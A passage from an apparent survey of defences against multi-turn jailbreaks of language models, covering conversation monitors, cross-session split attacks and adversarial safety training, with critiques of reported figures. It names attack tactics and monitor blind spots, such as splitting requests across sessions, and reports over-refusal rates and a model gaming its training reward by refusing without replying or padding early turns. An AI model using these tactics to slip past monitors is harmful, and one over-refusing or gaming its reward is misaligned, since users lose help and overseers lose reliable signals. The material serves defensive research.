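On a test of 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. A Llama model that read only the last four turns caught 36.2%, which illustrates how many jailbreaks a short window can miss. The comparison favours the new detector because its developers had trained it for this task, while the others were general-purpose models. Its harmless training examples also came largely from the same four public collections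 as the harmless test examples. The developers removed overlapping conversations, but the detector could still have learned to recognise those collections.

The tests in which the developers removed parts of their own design are more informative. Averaging the message summaries, with the same training data, cut detection to 75.6% and raised false positives to 4.6%. A version that read the summaries in order but couldn't look back at the words still caught 90.8% of jailbreaks, but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. According to the paper, the extra flags came from harmless instructional conversations. This is plausible, because a good tutorial also becomes steadily more specific. The way a conversation develops seems to be enough to identify a possible jailbreak, but not to confirm one.

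Even a 2.8% false-alarm rate would mean 28,000 interruptions per million harmless conversations. The real rate should be lower, because the test includes harmless conversations written to resemble attacks. But the detector gave only one verdict per conversation, after the last user message. Running it at every turn would create more chances for false alarms, and the paper doesn't report a delay or measure how early a correct alarm would come. The detector reads at most 24 messages, or about twelve exchanges, so it misses the start of a longer conversation. The developers leave the problem of attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

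A third approach represents the conversation as a graph. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes G-Guard, which extracts the people, things and ideas from each user message and links them to that message and to each other. A message that mentions something from turn 1 is therefore connected to turn 1, however many turns come between. G-Guard also finds the most similar question in a database of labelled single questions and adds it to the graph. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then decides whether the newest message is harmful. In long conversations, G-Guard drops the parts of the graph that seem least relevant, which keeps its speed roughly constant but can lose evidence spread over many turns.

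G-Guard scored 100% on conversations built from HarmBench requests, but that test appears to contain only attacks, because every system's accuracy on it equals its detection rate. If so, a system that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. On conversations built from JailbreakBench, another public test, G-Guard detected 79% of harmful questions, and 75% of its flags were correct. If half the questions were harmful, which fits the other figures, it flagged about 26% of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a general assistant.

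Without the database, G-Guard's accuracy on JailbreakBench fell from 76% to 53%, barely better than guessing, so most of its advantage over guessing came from the lookup, at least on this test. The questions in the database and the test conversations both come from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, so the lookup may sometimes have found the exact question behind an attack. All the attacks used one method, ActorAttack, and Huang and colleagues say they are uncertain how G-Guard would handle new ones.

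### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Instead of asking how suspicious a conversation has become, a monitor can ask whether the user now has enough information to do harm. TurnGate, the monitor that Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose, reads the history together with the reply the assistant is about to send. In the notation of the attack loop, with $\hat r_t$ for the unsent reply, it looks for

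$$t^* = \min\{t : H_{t-1},\, q_t \text{ and } \hat r_t \text{ together suffice to enable the harm}\}.$$

In the piano conversation, $t^*$ is 4, the turn with the reply about keys. Stopping that reply protects the answer, though an honest solver loses one hint. Stopping earlier would take away hints the newspaper allows, and stopping at turn 5 would be too late to protect the answer. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't reliably locate $t^*$, because $t^*$ depends on what the assistant has disclosed.

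It is hard for a monitor to judge when a model's answers together give a user enough information to cause harm, because that depends on what the user already knows, which the monitor can't see. A user who already has most of the information may need only one more hint. A developer can set the threshold for a well-informed attacker, but then ordinary users get blocked sooner.

The team trained TurnGate on simulated attacks that branch according to the assistant's replies, and on harmless conversations that look suspicious. They also tested it live against attackers that changed their plans during the dialogue, and describe its over-refusal rate as exceptionally low. Live testing is more demanding than replaying old transcripts, but an attacker that reacts to blocked replies may not have been designed to exploit TurnGate's sufficiency criterion.

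*SpecGuard*, from October 2026, uses written rules instead of a trained judgement. It first turns each exchange into yes-or-no facts from a list of 15, such as whether the user pursues a harmful goal, whether the reply gives procedural detail, and whether it is an effective refusal. Then it checks the sequence of facts against ten forbidden patterns. One of them, slightly simplified, is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful goal} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{substantive help})\big).$$

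**F** means "at some turn" and **X** means "at the next turn". The pattern matches if the user reveals a harmful goal, then asks the assistant to go on, and the assistant helps. The request to go on may look innocent on its own. Every pattern requires some help from the assistant, so an attempt shouldn't raise an alarm if the assistant refuses throughout. Each alarm also lists the rule and the turns behind it, which gives a reviewer much more to check than a score of 1.10 would.

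The developers compared SpecGuard with four open guard models. The table shows the guard model that detected the most attacks on each test. "Detected" is the share of attack conversations flagged, and "false positives" is the share of harmless conversations flagged.

| Test | SpecGuard detected | SpecGuard false positives | Guard model | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% | 3.0% |
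| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | WildGuard-7B | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | GuardReasoner-8B | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The guard models scored each exchange separately, without the conversation history, and a conversation counted as flagged if any exchange was flagged. The table therefore doesn't show how well the models would have done with the history. SpecGuard's false-positive rate on English conversations is also about twelve times WildGuard's.

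On the English SafeDialBench, SpecGuard's four rules about a single exchange caught about 91% of the attacks that the full system caught. The six rules about consecutive exchanges added 172 correct alarms and only 14 of the roughly 175 false alarms. Most false alarms therefore came from how SpecGuard evaluates single exchanges. The two kinds of rules aren't fully separate, because some of the 15 facts already summarise earlier turns.

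SpecGuard took an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor, without using a language model. This figure excludes the delay from waiting for a complete reply. To block a reply, SpecGuard holds it until it is finished, so the user would no longer see the text as the assistant writes it. SpecGuard is fast because it checks text with 52 fixed matchers, but these are probably also its main weakness because they can miss the same meaning in unfamiliar wording. The developers acknowledge that published rules could help attackers adapt, and they tested SpecGuard only on existing datasets.

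### Intervening during the dialogue

A monitor can warn the assistant of a risk instead of ending the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), by researchers at Duke University and Accenture, describes a moderator called STREAM that works this way. The researchers fine-tuned it on dialogues that people had annotated for hidden intent. When it detects such intent, it alerts the assistant, which then decides how to reply. A mistaken warning should therefore do less damage than a mistaken block, since the assistant can still answer, but the weakness is that the model under attack makes the final decision.

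According to the paper, STREAM reduces the attack success rate by 51.2% with little loss of capability. A starting rate of 80%, for example, could fall to 39% (a relative cut) or 29% (a cut in percentage points), so many attacks would still succeed.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a running score with graded responses. At each turn, a language model rates the newest message from 1 (harmless) to 5. Two further checks judge whether the conversation so far looks like an attack and whether the assistant's last reply could help one. Their verdicts from the previous turn combine into a history term $\Omega$, and the score is

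$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}.$$

The factor in brackets shrinks as the current rating $R_i$ rises, so history raises the score most when the newest message looks mild. The assistant answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. Suppose $\Omega$ is 2. A message rated 3, which would otherwise get a restricted answer, scores 4 and gets a refusal. A completely harmless message, rated 1, scores 3 and gets a restricted answer.

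THRD also adds a penalty when the score rises over three turns. The condition, as Ma and colleagues write it, is also met when the score stays level, so the chemistry student who keeps asking similar questions would incur the penalty too. Once THRD has refused one message, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

The table shows the results against X-Teaming, the automated attack used to build XGuard-Train. Ma and colleagues applied PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, at every turn. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

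| Model and defence | ASR on HarmBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 100% | 9.6% |
| with PROACT | 63.5% | 19.7% |
| with SAGE | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| with THRD | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.7% | 16.0% |
| with PROACT | 47.4% | 16.8% |
| with SAGE | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| with THRD | 1.6% | 18.8% |

These are large reductions for a method that needs no training. The ASR probably isn't calculated per target, because the paper reports a rate of 0.2% on another set of 100 requests, which is impossible if each request was run once. If the rate counts attempts, a persistent attacker would succeed on a larger share of targets than the reported rate. Ma and colleagues compared THRD only with single-message defences because they believed no others existed, but STREAM and G-Guard were both about a year old by then.

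The over-refusal figures don't settle the question of long harmless conversations either. Ma and colleagues trace most of the false positives to the rating of single messages, in which a phrase like "kill the process" can look violent, and not to the accumulation of risk. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so accumulation had no chance to cause any. The rule of permanent refusal makes this gap important. If THRD wrongly refused just 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, then

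$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless 20-turn conversations would end in a permanent refusal. Without the rule, the ASR on Llama-3-8B rises from 1.6% to 5.2%. For most assistants that seems a price worth paying, and Ma and colleagues themselves call the rule possibly too conservative for general use.

Delay is a more immediate obstacle. The checks take about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, and the check on the history takes up most of that time. Few people will wait that long for a chatbot, though faster hardware would help. The check on the assistant's last reply also runs one turn late by design, so it can't stop the reply that completes the harm.

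In the X-Teaming attacks, THRD most often first refused at turn 2. It refused at turn 1 in 18% of the attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama. This supports looking beyond the first message, but it also suggests that these attacks become detectable quickly. Ma and colleagues expect slower attacks, and attacks optimised against THRD's own prompts and scores, to be harder to stop, but they tested neither.

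*D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the assistant's replies, while preserving their meaning, to disrupt the feedback that guides an automated attacker's search. The approach is appealing because the defender doesn't have to decide who is an attacker, so there are no false positives in the usual sense. However, all users would wait longer for replies, and the answers might be slightly worse.

The method also can't remove prohibited information that a reply already contains, because the rewrite preserves the reply's meaning. It should therefore work best early in an attack and against programs that respond to fine differences in wording. A person reading the replies would probably not notice much, and an automated attacker could adapt by using a judge that depends less on wording.

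### Goals split across sessions or accounts

All these monitors reset with each new conversation. THRD's permanent refusal, for example, lasts only until the user opens a new chat. If the crossword reader asks for each hint in a separate chat, each transcript contains only one hint. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, splitting tasks this way made attacks more successful on average.

To catch an attack split across sessions, a service has to decide which sessions belong together, keep some record of them, and recognise that together they form an attack. The first step is easy if the attacker uses only one account. Linking several accounts requires weaker clues, such as a shared payment card, device or network address. Thousands of people at a university or office may share one network address, so a monitor that treated them as one user could mistake unrelated questions from a chemist, a novelist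 and a security student for a single attack.

Recognising a request that has been split across sessions is also hard. A user with 200 past sessions has 19,900 possible pairs of sessions and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, and a monitor can't examine them all. In practice it would have to store a short summary of each session and retrieve only those related to the current one. The summaries would have to include details that seemed harmless at the time, because a split request is made up of such details.

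Carrying a risk score from one session to the next takes fewer resources, but it brings back the problem of the chemistry student. With the decaying sum from the start of this section, the monitor would flag a pharmacist on the eighth day if they asked one question a day and each scored 0.25. People who work near forbidden subjects ask about them every day, so the users with the best reasons to ask would accumulate the highest scores.

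How much privacy users lose depends largely on how long the service keeps its records. The newspaper could delete its notes on each reader at midnight, when the answers stop being secret. Instructions for a weapon stay dangerous, so there is no obvious time to delete a record, and an attacker can always wait until the service does. As long as the service keeps its records, it holds a searchable history of what innocent people asked about their health, work and relationships. Summaries expose less than full transcripts, but a summary with enough detail to reveal a split attack will often include something embarrassing.

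A service can limit this by examining linked sessions only for accounts that have already given some reason for concern, so that far fewer innocent users have their sessions connected. OpenAI partly does this by giving its cyber-abuse monitors more context for high-risk accounts. But as with the first stage of a cascade, an attacker whose every request looks ordinary may never be classed as high-risk. OpenAI hasn't published how often it detects goals split across accounts. Anthropic's published results for its constitutional classifiers don't measure this either, because they cover single exchanges.

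## Training the model itself to resist multi-turn attacks

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without a monitor, and the only defence left is what the model has learned. Better refusals also help in a hosted service, because the classifiers then have fewer attacks to catch. Adversarial post-training tries to improve refusals by training a model further on attacks paired with the desired responses. The main methods differ in whether the model learns from a reply to copy, a choice between two replies, a score for how a conversation ended, or a target for its internal activations.

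### Copying a safe reply

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer takes a recorded attack, replaces the harmful reply with a safe one, and trains the model to reproduce the safe reply token by token. Write $h_t = (H_{t-1}, q_t)$ for everything the model has read by turn *t*, including the newest message, and $r^*$ for the safe reply. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(r^*_i \mid h_t,\, r^*_{<i}),$$

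where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the safe reply. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training works hardest on the tokens that the model finds unlikely.

SFT is simple, and it produced the gains from XGuard-Train, but its loss doesn't include the harmful reply. In the piano conversation, the model would learn that an explanation is a good reply at turn 4, but only indirectly that confirming the keys is a bad one. SFT also trains the model to copy everything about the example, including its wording. If every attack in the data ends in a refusal at turn 5 and every ordinary conversation is over by turn 2, the model can reduce its loss by refusing at turn 5.

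### Choosing between two replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the harmful reply as well. Each training example has one history and two replies to it, a preferred one $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+\mid h_t)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-\mid h_t)}\right).$$

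The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to that change, and $\sigma$ is the function that turned the classifiers' logits into probabilities.

At the start of training, both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred reply 148 times as likely and the rejected one 1/148 as likely, so that the logarithms are 5 and −5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. A 50-token reply becomes 148 times as likely if each token becomes only about 10% more likely.

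Because every term depends on $h_t$, the same reply can be preferred in one context and rejected in another. "Yes, it has keys" is a fine hint at turn 1 but a leak at turn 4, and a dataset of single exchanges can't represent that difference. DPO has two limits. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training can reduce it while making both replies less likely. Each pair also concerns a single turn and doesn't account for what happens afterwards.

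*MUSE* (2025) adapts preference training to dialogues. It reports attack success rates up to 24% lower than with standard DPO across three multi-turn attacks, including its own. The attack data came from Llama-3-8B but also helped a larger Llama and a Qwen model.

### MTSA: attacker and target improve in turn

A fixed set of attacks becomes less challenging as the model learns to resist them. In *MTSA* (Multi-Turn Safety Alignment), Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an attacking model, starting from Zephyr-7B, alongside the target. They sorted existing multi-turn attacks into four broad styles, wrote a few examples of each, and had a model generate 400 dialogues from the examples. Before each message in these dialogues, the attacker writes a private note on the target's last reply and what to try next. An attacker trained without the notes was clearly weaker.

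The team compared the full set of 400 dialogues with the 50, 100 and 200 that resembled each other least. After a round of further training, the set of 100 gave the best balance of harmfulness and variety.

The two models then went through three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The team draws 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts from pools of 2,073 and 3,000.
2. The attacker talks to the target for up to five turns.
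3. Where the target gave a harmful reply, the team generates alternatives. In the first round the target needed an added safety instruction to write good ones. Later it managed without.
4. The two models continue the conversation from each alternative, and a reward model scores the ending.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions form a pair, and both models train on their pairs.

The attacker trains with the DPO loss above, applied to its own messages instead of the replies. Its reward is for getting unsafe answers from the target and for variety. The target's reward combines harmlessness with helpfulness, so refusing everything scores badly.

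The continuation in step 4 is how future turns enter the target's training. Suppose the crossword assistant declines at turn 4 to confirm that the instrument has keys. It could offer a letter instead, or help with a crossing word. Both replies are safe at that moment, but the offer of a letter leads to a P at turn 5, and the answer is out. Scoring turn 4 alone would miss the difference. The target's loss instead uses the scores *R* and *R′* of the endings that followed replies *r* and *r′*:

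$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid h_t)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid h_t)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the target at the start of the round, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the target being trained, and $\eta$ controls how far $\pi_{\text{new}}$ may move. Guo and colleagues print the square on the reward difference alone, but they describe a least-squares problem, which requires squaring the whole expression.

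If the crossing-word reply led to a score of 0.9 and the letter reply to 0.2, the difference is 0.7. With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero when the odds of the first reply over the second have grown by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about two. DPO would keep pushing the replies apart, but training with this loss stops there, and it changes the model little when both endings are equally good. The weakness of this loss is that its scores are noisy, because a good reply can lead to a bad ending by chance.

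The table shows the results after each round. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 200 target requests for which the attacker from the end of training succeeded. CoSafe is a separate multi-turn safety test, and the next two columns measure general ability.

| Target and round | ASR | Harmful on CoSafe | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 74.5% | 41.2% | 6.76 | 78.4 | 28.3% |
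| round 1 | 42.5% | 27.6% | 6.72 | 78.0 | 24.6% |
| round 2 | 30.5% | 21.8% | 6.74 | 78.5 | 23.5% |
| round 3 | 23.5% | 18.8% | 6.78 | 77.5 | 23.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 50.5% | 39.4% | 5.64 | 71.4 | 34.0% |
| round 1 | 32.0% | 25.8% | 5.61 | 70.4 | 27.3% |
| round 2 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 5.59 | 69.7 | 26.5% |
| round 3 | 24.0% | 15.4% | 5.57 | 70.2 | 25.2% |

General ability hardly changed, and the share of harmful replies to single prompts fell by about half on both models. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's results table shows the rate falling, as above, while its text gives a rise of 5.62%.

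The ASR figures also understate the target's vulnerability. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, although a 4 means the reply contains explicitly prohibited content. Li and colleagues' survey counted both a 4 and a 5 as successes.

More than half of the total improvement on both models came in the first round. One likely reason is that the attacker improved little after that. Between the first and third rounds, its average success rate across six models rose from 58% to 64%, and its success rate on GPT-4o rose only from 65% to 66.5%. The attacker was also built for short conversations, and the replies it elicited became less harmful after about turn 4. A target trained only against this attacker therefore gets no practice resisting attacks that build slowly over longer conversations.

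MTSA takes slightly more computation than training on only the last turn. Guo and colleagues estimate that it uses 2,158 tokens per example, including 982 to continue the conversations, compared with 1,792 for last-turn training. That is 20% more. They report 17% because they divided the difference by the larger number.

### Self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as an attack, then answers it under different instructions. In each role, the model reasons privately before it acts. A classifier scores the result, and training updates the model immediately, whereas MTSA collects a batch of dialogues first.

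Half the requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses half its games.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still drew replies that scored below zero on average, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then switch to refusing, which always scores zero. The original state would therefore not be an equilibrium. The proof relies on the classifier's safety scores and bounds only the average score of replies to each prompt. Liu and colleagues also say that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a stricter equilibrium that covers every reply the defender might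 give, but they too can only approximate it.

Both methods train on single exchanges, so X-Teaming, the automated attack behind XGuard-Train, tests whether their protection extends to conversations. Self-RedTeam reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 88% to 62% on a model with three billion parameters, from 88% to 80% on one with seven billion, and from 76% to 66% on one with 14 billion. These percentages are all even whole numbers, which would fit a test with only 50 targets. If so, the drop on the seven-billion-parameter model amounts to four targets. On the same models, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that refines a single prompt, fell by a relative 39% to 51%.

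Wen and colleagues use separate models for attacker and defender because they argue that training one model in both roles produces conflicting training signals. On the seven-billion-parameter model, they measured X-Teaming's attack success rate at 94.9% before training, 89.9% with Self-RedTeam and 85.4% with their own method. They call this a substantial improvement, but it would make little difference to an attacker who may try ten approaches per target.

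*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, trained attackers that hold multi-turn conversations and adapt to each reply. The best of them succeeded on about 90% of targets against GPT-4.1. But the paper reports results only for defenders trained against single-turn attackers, and it doesn't test them on multi-turn attacks. MTSA therefore remains unusual in training the target model against a live multi-turn opponent.

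### Changing internal representations

All these methods change what the model is likely to write. Circuit breakers, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced, change how the model represents harmful content internally. The developer needs a set of harmful exchanges and a set of ordinary ones. For each text *x*, let $a(x)$ be the original model's activations at certain layers and $a'(x)$ those of the model in training. In simplified form, the loss is

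$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = c_1 \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(a(x_{\text{harm}}),\, a'(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + c_2\, \lVert a(x_{\text{ok}}) - a'(x_{\text{ok}}) \rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps its activations on other text in place. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two terms.

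The training uses no target reply, so the model doesn't learn to refuse in any particular words. It loses the ability to continue a harmful text coherently, which explains the gibberish that the Scale AI red-teamers complained about. Usefully, the defence can act in the middle of a reply, and in one case in the 2024 paper the circuit breakers take effect only after the model has started to write.

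Bullwinkel and colleagues found in their earlier study that Crescendo conversations often fail to trigger circuit breakers. The defence's effect may also depend heavily on the model. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of disguised harmful prompts on one test only fell from 30.3% to 29.7%. In the same comparison, LAT, which disturbs activations during training, removed nearly all harmful replies, but it also reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that the Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

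### Deciding before answering

A model can also learn to reason about whether it should answer a request before answering it. In the fullest version, the developer shows a model the written safety policy, has it reason about how the rules apply to a request, and then trains on that reasoning with the policy removed, so that the model has to recall the rules itself. OpenAI has used this approach, which it calls deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models. A crossword assistant trained this way could recall that no answer may appear before midnight, check the puzzle's date and list the hints given so far. In principle, it would treat today's puzzle and yesterday's differently even if the questions were identical.

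Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, tested a smaller version on multi-turn attacks. At each turn, their model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply, without reasoning over a written policy. The design builds on earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so an attacker who gets the model to open helpfully has nearly succeeded. The explicit decision replaces that opening.

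The format also makes the reward simple. Each training conversation grew from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so a rule can check whether the decision matches, without a judge. The model still learned to exploit loopholes. It could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and no reply, so Ma and colleagues required a reply. When a whole conversation shared one length limit, the model padded its easy early replies until no room was left for the hard ones, so each turn got its own limit. A second version based the reward on a classifier's verdict on the reply and added a third option, a safe redirection.

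Ma and colleagues' comparison is the most useful so far because they trained the rival methods on the same data. The table shows the share of attacks that got a safe reply, averaged over five tests, the same share on MHJ (the human jailbreaks from the Scale AI study), and the refusal rate on XSB, a set of harmless prompts. X-Boundary, like circuit breakers, works on internal representations.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe, average | safe, MHJ | over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: safe, average | safe, MHJ | over-refusal |
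|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| SFT | 75.9% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| MUSE's method | 67.2% | 45.3% | 33.2% | 85.7% | 61.5% | 40.9% |
| MTSA's loss | 69.2% | 47.1% | 36.5% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 53.5% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 64.6% | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| Decision format, prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 33.8% | 71.8% | 46.9% | 37.9% |
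| Decision format, trained by rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |
| Decision format, trained by classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

Deciding first gave the safest models. The abstract describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to reconcile with models that refuse half or more of the harmless prompts in XSB. Part of the lead comes from refusing more readily. On Qwen, the classifier-trained version and MUSE's method are within two points of each other on both average safety and over-refusal. On Llama, the advantage looks more real, since X-Boundary refused as many harmless prompts and let through nearly twice as many attacks.

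The ranking of the other methods depends on the model. SFT beat DPO on Llama but trailed it by 20 points on Qwen. MTSA's training loss did no better than plain DPO on Llama and somewhat better on Qwen, where the model trained with it also refused far more often. The comparison tested only part of MTSA, because it applied MTSA's way of scoring future turns to fixed data and left out the attacker that improves each round.

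The results also bear on a disagreement about which turns to train on. Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly, because harm builds up over the conversation. Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn, arguing that the many easy early turns would otherwise dominate. Ma and colleagues' models did better, but they also used the decision format, so the question is still open.

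Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In the Cisco tests, Grok resisted multi-turn attacks better with reasoning on. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from their method, Llama answered only 53% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 94% with it. Wen and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen, where making the defender reason lowered the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered from 94.5% to 70%. Both groups used small models that weren't built to reason, so their results may not hold for models that were.

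### From known attacks to new ones

Developers train on the attacks they have and hope that the model will resist others. The table groups the published results by whether the test introduced new requests, a new attacker or a new family of attacks, and gives attack success rates before and after training. The rates for *ShallowDefend* are for the version trained by rule and show the share of replies that weren't safe.

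| Defence and model | Test | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA, Zephyr-7B | Same attacker, latest version | 74.5% | 23.5% | 68% |
| | New attacker (ActorAttack) | 43.5% | 12.5% | 71% |
| | New attacker (RedQueen) | 57.5% | 19.5% | 66% |
| *ShallowDefend*, Llama-3.1-8B | Same attackers, new requests | 45.5% | 1.2% | 97% |
| | Human attacks (MHJ) | 62.0% | 41.5% | 33% |
| *ShallowDefend*, Qwen3-8B | Same attackers, new requests | 50.8% | 2.9% | 94% |
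| | Human attacks (MHJ) | 77.7% | 24.8% | 68% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | New single-turn attacker (PAIR) | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| | New family, multi-turn (X-Teaming) | 88.0% | 80.0% | 9% |
| *MAGIC*, Qwen2.5-7B | New family, multi-turn (X-Teaming) | 94.9% | 85.4% | 10% |

Training works very well against the attackers a model was trained on. *ShallowDefend* nearly eliminated successful attacks from the five families in its training data, even on requests that were not in that data.

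The MTSA results are the best evidence that training can carry over to a new attacker, since the target resisted ActorAttack and RedQueen about as well as it resisted the attacker it trained against. Guo and colleagues call these two attacks out-of-domain, but they knew about both when they sorted existing methods into the four styles that their own attacker learned, so the attacks are probably new programs that use familiar tactics.

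Results are much weaker when the attacks come from a different family than those used in training. Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, which had trained only on single exchanges, reduced X-Teaming's success by about a tenth. Results against the human attacks fall in between. Two of the five families in *ShallowDefend*'s training data use tactics that Ma and colleagues credit to the same Scale AI study that produced MHJ, so the human attacks weren't entirely unfamiliar. These attacks were also static recordings, so a live red-teamer would probably do better.

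So the central claim holds for attacks that resemble the training data, but the benefit shrinks as attacks differ more from it. All the models in the table have seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models may generalise better, but none of these studies trained a model close to the current frontier.

### Refusing by surface cues

If harmful training examples share a style that harmless ones lack, a model can do well in training just by refusing the style.

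Wen and colleagues removed the attacker from their method and trained the defender on plain harmful prompts alone. The resulting model let through 12.7% of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full version, and still answered 99.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts written in the disguised style, down from 99.2% before training. A developer who tested only disguised attacks and plain safe prompts would have missed this drop and judged this model the best.

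Surface cues can also affect the reply. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples of a successful defence, the trained model opens its later replies with a disclaimer and then keeps answering in general terms. GPT-4o scored those replies 2 and 3 out of 5, so the attack counted as a failure. The model seems to have learned how to begin a refusal better than it learned to withhold help.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, as Self-RedTeam does when its attacker rewrites innocent requests. The full version of *MAGIC* also does this, and it answered 96.8% of the disguised harmless prompts. If the two versions of *MAGIC* are comparable, adding these prompts also let through seven percentage points more attacks.

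Matching harmless conversations to attacks only in form may not be enough. Ma and colleagues took harmless dialogues from a general collection and matched them to the attacks in length and surface form, so that neither could serve as a cue. Their models still refused many harmless prompts. A likely reason is that ordinary dialogues rarely touch on sensitive subjects, so the subject remained a cue. Self-RedTeam used harmless requests that mimic harmful ones, and its models answered between 89% and 96% of XSTest's safe prompts. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the models would refuse someone twenty turns into an innocent conversation about poisons.

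### When the attacker runs out of tactics

An attacking model has its own shortcut, which is to find one tactic that works and repeat it. Several of these studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at the same request. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the attacker tries four messages. Two use a fictional setting and score 0.9, while the other two score 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the fictional setting becomes more common. Before long all four attempts use it and score 0.9. Every advantage is then zero, and nothing rewards the attacker for trying anything else.

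Something similar happened in the Microsoft experiments, where the trained attacker put almost every request into a fictional setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is one reason their defender did less well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. With the stronger of two attackers, ASR fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one set of adversarial prompts, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older jailbreaks in a different style.

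Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two token-level fixes for the uniformity of the attacks. A bonus for less predictable wording made the messages look more varied, but mostly in phrasing, and the attacker's success rate dropped from 83.9% to 73.4%. When the bonus was slightly too large, the attacker wrote nonsense. The other fix stabilised the training but left the attacks as uniform as before. The researchers conclude that the reward has to recognise different strategies rather than different words, but they haven't yet tried such a reward.

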